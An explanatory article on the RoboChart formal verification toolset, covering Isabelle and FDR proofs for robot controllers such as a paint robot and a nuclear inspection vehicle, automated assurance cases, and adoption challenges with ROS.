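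The proof is by induction. Isabelle has to show that the machine cannot get stuck in its initial state, and that if it has not got stuck so far, it will not get stuck in the next state. For *GasAnalysis* this gave six goals, which Isabelle split into 18 smaller ones, proving 15 of them automatically. A tool called sledgehammer, which passes problems to other automated provers, found proofs for the last three.

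One of those three concerned the state *Analysis*. The machine leaves this state by one transition if the result is "gas detected" and by another if it is "no gas". The Isabelle proof had to show that these are the only possible results, since a third would leave the machine stuck there. In *GasDetected*, the guards are a condition and its negation, so one of them is always true and the proof doesn't need to instantiate the intensity or the threshold.

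This method covered much less of RoboChart than FDR does. Foster and colleagues left out time, shared variables, operations, "during" actions, and states inside other states. They also gave the machine a simpler mathematical meaning, as a single loop instead of a set of parallel processes, and did not prove that the two meanings agree.

By 2026, engineers could request an Isabelle proof through the same process as an FDR check. Yan and colleagues applied it to the Last Response Engine, a safety monitor for an autonomous underwater vehicle that could collide with structures on the seabed. The monitor has five states and 18 transitions. FDR could not check the model directly because its parameters include real numbers, so they instead used a version written as a Z-Machine, a set of variables and the operations that change them. The proof method `deadlock_free` derived the conditions for the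 monitor never to deadlock, and sledgehammer generated the one remaining line of the proof.

The proof shows that the monitor cannot deadlock, but not that it prevents collisions. Yan and colleagues checked only deadlock freedom in Isabelle. They used FDR to check requirements about the order and timing of events, so those results depend on the chosen instantiation.

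## Where RoboChart has been used and how it has been received

Engineers outside York have applied RoboChart to the high-voltage controller of an industrial paint robot and to the design of a nuclear inspection vehicle.

### A paint robot that had passed its tests

Murray, Anisi and colleagues (2020) used RoboChart to check the software of a paint robot's voltage controller in *Safety Assurance of a High Voltage Controller for an Industrial Robotic System*. Some paint robots charge their paint to about 50–100 kilovolts so that it is drawn to the earthed object being painted, and a stray spark can set fire to the paint in the air. The controller compares the measured voltage with the requested voltage and adjusts a drive signal that raises or lowers the output. Four of the five authors worked at Norwegian universities, and the fifth, Pedro Ribeiro, is one of RoboChart's creators.

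An earlier version of the controller had passed its usual tests before its faults were discovered. One fault occurred when the 24-volt supply went off while the set point was above zero. The software cleared the set point but left the drive signal on, so the voltage rose when the power returned, until a limit check cut it off. In another, the controller froze when the supply failed and kept producing high voltage until someone reset it or switched it off. Each fault required several events in a particular order that the tests had not covered.

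After an upgrade had corrected these faults, Murray and colleagues drew a state machine from the new C++ code and checked five properties:

- The voltage is zero exactly when the set point is zero.
- The drive signal is zero whenever the 24-volt supply is off.
- The set point is zero whenever the supply is off.
- The machine cannot deadlock.
- The machine can reach every state.

All five held, both in FDR and in Simulink Design Verifier, which checks Simulink models. Each tool took a few minutes. The checks found no new faults, but they gave evidence that the upgrade had removed the old ones.

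The first property treats each voltage as either on or off, so a controller that produced 90 kilovolts with a set point of 60 would satisfy it. One of the original faults was a mismatch of this kind. The second property covers its cause, which was the drive signal being left on. The results also depend on a hand-drawn model, so a mistake in the model could hide a mistake in the code.

Whether the real voltage follows the set point depends on both the electronics and the software. *Safety assurance of an industrial robotic control system using hardware/software co-verification* (2021) therefore combines a RoboChart model of the software with a Simulink model of the hardware, for the same kind of controller in a robot made by ABB. It verifies a property of the hardware in Simulink, then relies on that property when using FDR to check the complete system.

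### A nuclear inspection vehicle

The nuclear example came from researchers at the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum, none of them from York (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*). They modelled an illustrative mission, not a robot in service. In the mission, a small vehicle visits four points in a nuclear store in a fixed order and measures the radiation at each.

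Their module has three controllers. One navigates, one drives the motors, and a safety wrapper between them passes on or blocks commands. If radiation exceeds a first threshold, the wrapper slows the vehicle. Above a second threshold, it stops the vehicle, which waits for people to recover it.

Abeywickrama and colleagues list eight assertions on matters such as the order of the route, the vehicle's speed and what happens when the battery runs low. They show FDR's results for two of them, which confirm that the wrapper's state machine is deterministic and free of deadlock in both the untimed and timed versions. The machine has only 209 states in FDR. They report no design faults from the checks.

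Their speed assertion shows why an engineer may need several checks for one requirement. After a "red" radiation reading, the specification allows only one next event, a command to set the speed to zero. But the check uses the traces model, so a wrapper that received the reading and then did nothing would pass. Requiring freedom from deadlock rules this out, because the wrapper must then offer some event and the specification allows only the stop command. Another assertion requires the speed to change immediately.

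### From a requirement to a safety argument

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for claims about a system, such as that it is acceptably safe. Many safety standards require one. Abeywickrama and colleagues connect their FDR results to the assurance case by hand, so the evidence can go out of date when the model changes. Yan and colleagues, who all work at York, automate this connection.

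The engineer first enters each requirement into a template in Kapture, a requirements tool. The template for deadlines has blanks for a trigger, a time limit and a response. To require the chemical detector to read its odometer within one time unit of meeting an obstacle, the engineer enters `sys::obstacle.in`, `1` and `sys::odometer.in`. A program turns the completed template into an assertion. RoboTool then runs the appropriate checker, and another program places the result beside the claim in the assurance case, whether the check passed or failed. After a change to the model, a new run replaces the old evidence.

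Yan and colleagues tried the workflow on four robots:

| Robot | States / transitions in the diagrams | Assertions | Checker | Time for automated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | 8 / 11 | 3 | PRISM | 0.10 s |
| Paint robot | 7 / 10 | 4 | FDR | 0.36 s |
| Underwater vehicle | 5 / 18 | 1 | Isabelle | 0.67 s |
| Robot that unscrews laptop screens | 25 / 35 | 4 | FDR | 0.18 s |

These times cover generating the assertions and updating the assurance case, but not running the checks. PRISM, which calculates probabilities, took about 40 seconds to check each of eight cases of one mail-robot requirement. For one property of the paint robot, FDR explored 210,022 states, although the diagrams contain seven. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their models are relatively small and do not represent industrial-scale applications.

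Most of the human effort goes into the templates. Yan and colleagues estimate from their own experience that structuring a requirement takes 5 to 10 minutes and saves the engineer 3 to 10 minutes of writing an assertion and 1 to 2 minutes of updating the assurance case. They call the total saving substantial, but by their figures the first run may save nothing. For 30 requirements, the engineer would spend 150 to 300 minutes on templates to avoid 120 to 360 minutes of other work. The gain is clearer later, because each complete rerun saves another 30 to 60 minutes of updating evidence.

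The templates also reduce the risk of errors in the CSP. For requirements that already had hand-written assertions, the generated ones gave the same results. However, the template for "when this event occurs, that one must follow" has the same limitation as the nuclear vehicle's speed assertion, so an engineer should pair it with a deadlock check.

### Probability and simulation

RoboChart now has probabilistic junctions, where a machine takes each path with a stated probability. RoboTool can translate models that use them for PRISM. In *RoboCertProb*, Ye and Woodcock (2024), both from York, added a restricted form of English for stating probabilistic properties, and used it on the paint robot and on a farm robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light. In the mail-robot example, PRISM confirmed that the probability of running out of power at any given office was below 0.5. This is a lenient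 requirement, since the robot could still be almost certain to run out of power at one of the eight offices.

The York group created a companion language, RoboSim, for simulation. Cavalcanti, Barnett and colleagues explain in *RoboStar technology* that a RoboSim model reads its inputs once per cycle. If an obstacle appears between readings, the simulated robot does not react until the next one. RoboTool can generate a RoboSim model consistent with a RoboChart design, but only on the assumption that no events occur between readings. RoboSim also includes diagrams for the robot's physical parts and movement, which RoboChart leaves out.

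### What robot programmers do now

Few robot software developers use methods like these. In *Beyond the Control Equations*, Chur, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) examined 184 controllers from 141 open-source projects on GitHub. All the projects used ROS (Robot Operating System), the most widely used robot middleware. A ROS system consists of programs called nodes that exchange messages.

Chur and colleagues found no project that used model checking or runtime monitoring, where a program checks for violations while the robot runs. They found signs of testing in 90 projects, or 64%. Simulation was the most common method, but programmers mostly ran simulations by hand and judged the robot's behaviour by eye. Only one project supplied predefined scenarios for repeated tests. Companies may verify their private code more thoroughly, and some projects may have had tests that left no files.

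The study's controllers are often feedback loops that calculate motor commands from sensor readings, whereas RoboChart mainly describes how a robot switches between activities. For example, RoboChart could help check that a robot stops when a sensor signal is too old, but not that a feedback loop is mathematically stable.

Chur and colleagues suggest that programmers may avoid formal verification because tool support is limited, integration is difficult and accessible workflows are lacking. They also think that tools such as RoboChart focus on "idealized workflows" and generated code, while most programmers write controllers by hand and integrate them into ROS.

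### Does it work with ROS?

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues reported in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (August 2026) that RoboTool generates C++ but does not yet deploy code in ROS automatically. To run the generated code as a ROS node, an engineer therefore has to write the connection to ROS messages.

Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, raise the same objection and two others. They find it unclear how RoboChart would represent the building blocks of ROS2, the current generation of ROS. They also criticise RoboChart for leaving out the robot's physical interaction with its surroundings.

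Cavalcanti and colleagues partly answer the question about building blocks. They modelled the existing ROS software of a self-driving passenger pod, using a RoboChart controller for one group of nodes and state machines for the behaviour inside it. This shows that RoboChart can describe a ROS system, but they built the model from finished software, so it does not show how to turn a new design into working ROS code.

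The objection about physical behaviour matters most when a requirement depends on a robot's size or speed. Trinh and colleagues use Timed Rebeca, a language that describes a system as separate actors that respond to timed messages. Their model includes rectangular robots moving on a grid, the robots' speeds and the interval between laser scans. The model checker found a collision in each of two unsafe configurations, but two of five ROS2 simulations passed in one and three of five in the other.

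Timed Rebeca did not solve the problem of moving from model to code, though. Trinh and colleagues wrote the model and the ROS2 program separately and compared them with spot checks. The checker also ran out of memory on a 16 GB laptop when there were more than ten robots or the paths were longer.

The method of Luckcuck and colleagues may be a better fit for a team that already has ROS software. The engineer writes a contract for each important node, with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. If one node's guarantee implies the next node's assumption, the engineer can combine the contracts into a property of the whole chain. A tool called VANDA then generates monitors that check the guarantees while the robot runs.

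These contracts state only that a correct output will come eventually, whereas RoboChart can set precise deadlines. A monitor detects a violation only after it has happened, so to prevent violations the team must verify the nodes beforehand, using a method it chooses itself.

Luckcuck and colleagues also describe work on GenoM, another framework for modular robot software. This work uses model checking to check for deadlocks and safety violations, and generates controllers that coordinate the components. It is an obvious alternative to RoboChart for teams already committed to GenoM, while RoboChart lets teams design software without first choosing a framework.

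### How much CSP must an engineer know?

Murray et al. and Abeywickrama et al. both wrote some specifications directly in CSP rather than in RoboTool's restricted English. Murray et al. think Simulink is easier for most practitioners to start with, while RoboTool offers experienced users more advanced options.

With Yan and colleagues' templates, engineers can state several common kinds of requirement without writing CSP. They still have to find the full name of each event, such as `sys::ctrl::Movement::flag.out`, and know whether it is an input or an output. The templates cannot express that one event must come immediately after another, and the only timed requirements they cover are deadlines. Ye and Woodcock mention that engineers can also state properties as sequence diagrams, which show the messages that parts of a system exchange.

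A team may therefore not need a CSP specialist if its requirements fit these forms. Otherwise, it will still need someone who can write CSP and understands the names and structure of the model RoboTool generates.

### How easy is it to learn?

There is little evidence on usability. Murray and colleagues compared the usability of RoboTool and Simulink, but based the comparison on their own work on one controller. They warn that RoboChart's level of abstraction can be difficult for engineers used to simulations with specific inputs. Yan and colleagues describe the knowledge needed for their templates as manageable but "non-trivial". Neither team ran a trial in which engineers new to RoboChart carried out set tasks.

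Better ways to explore a model might help newcomers. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* presents a program that lets a user choose events and watch how the model responds. Using it revealed several issues in one RoboChart model. The York researchers had to prepare part of each animation by hand, so engineers did not yet have a ready-made feature.

Because no user study is available, a team considering RoboChart would do well to try it on one small safety function before committing a whole project. Software with a known fault that ordinary tests missed, as in the paint robot, would be a useful choice. The team could model both the faulty and corrected versions, check whether FDR finds the fault, and record how long its engineers take to build the model and write the properties.
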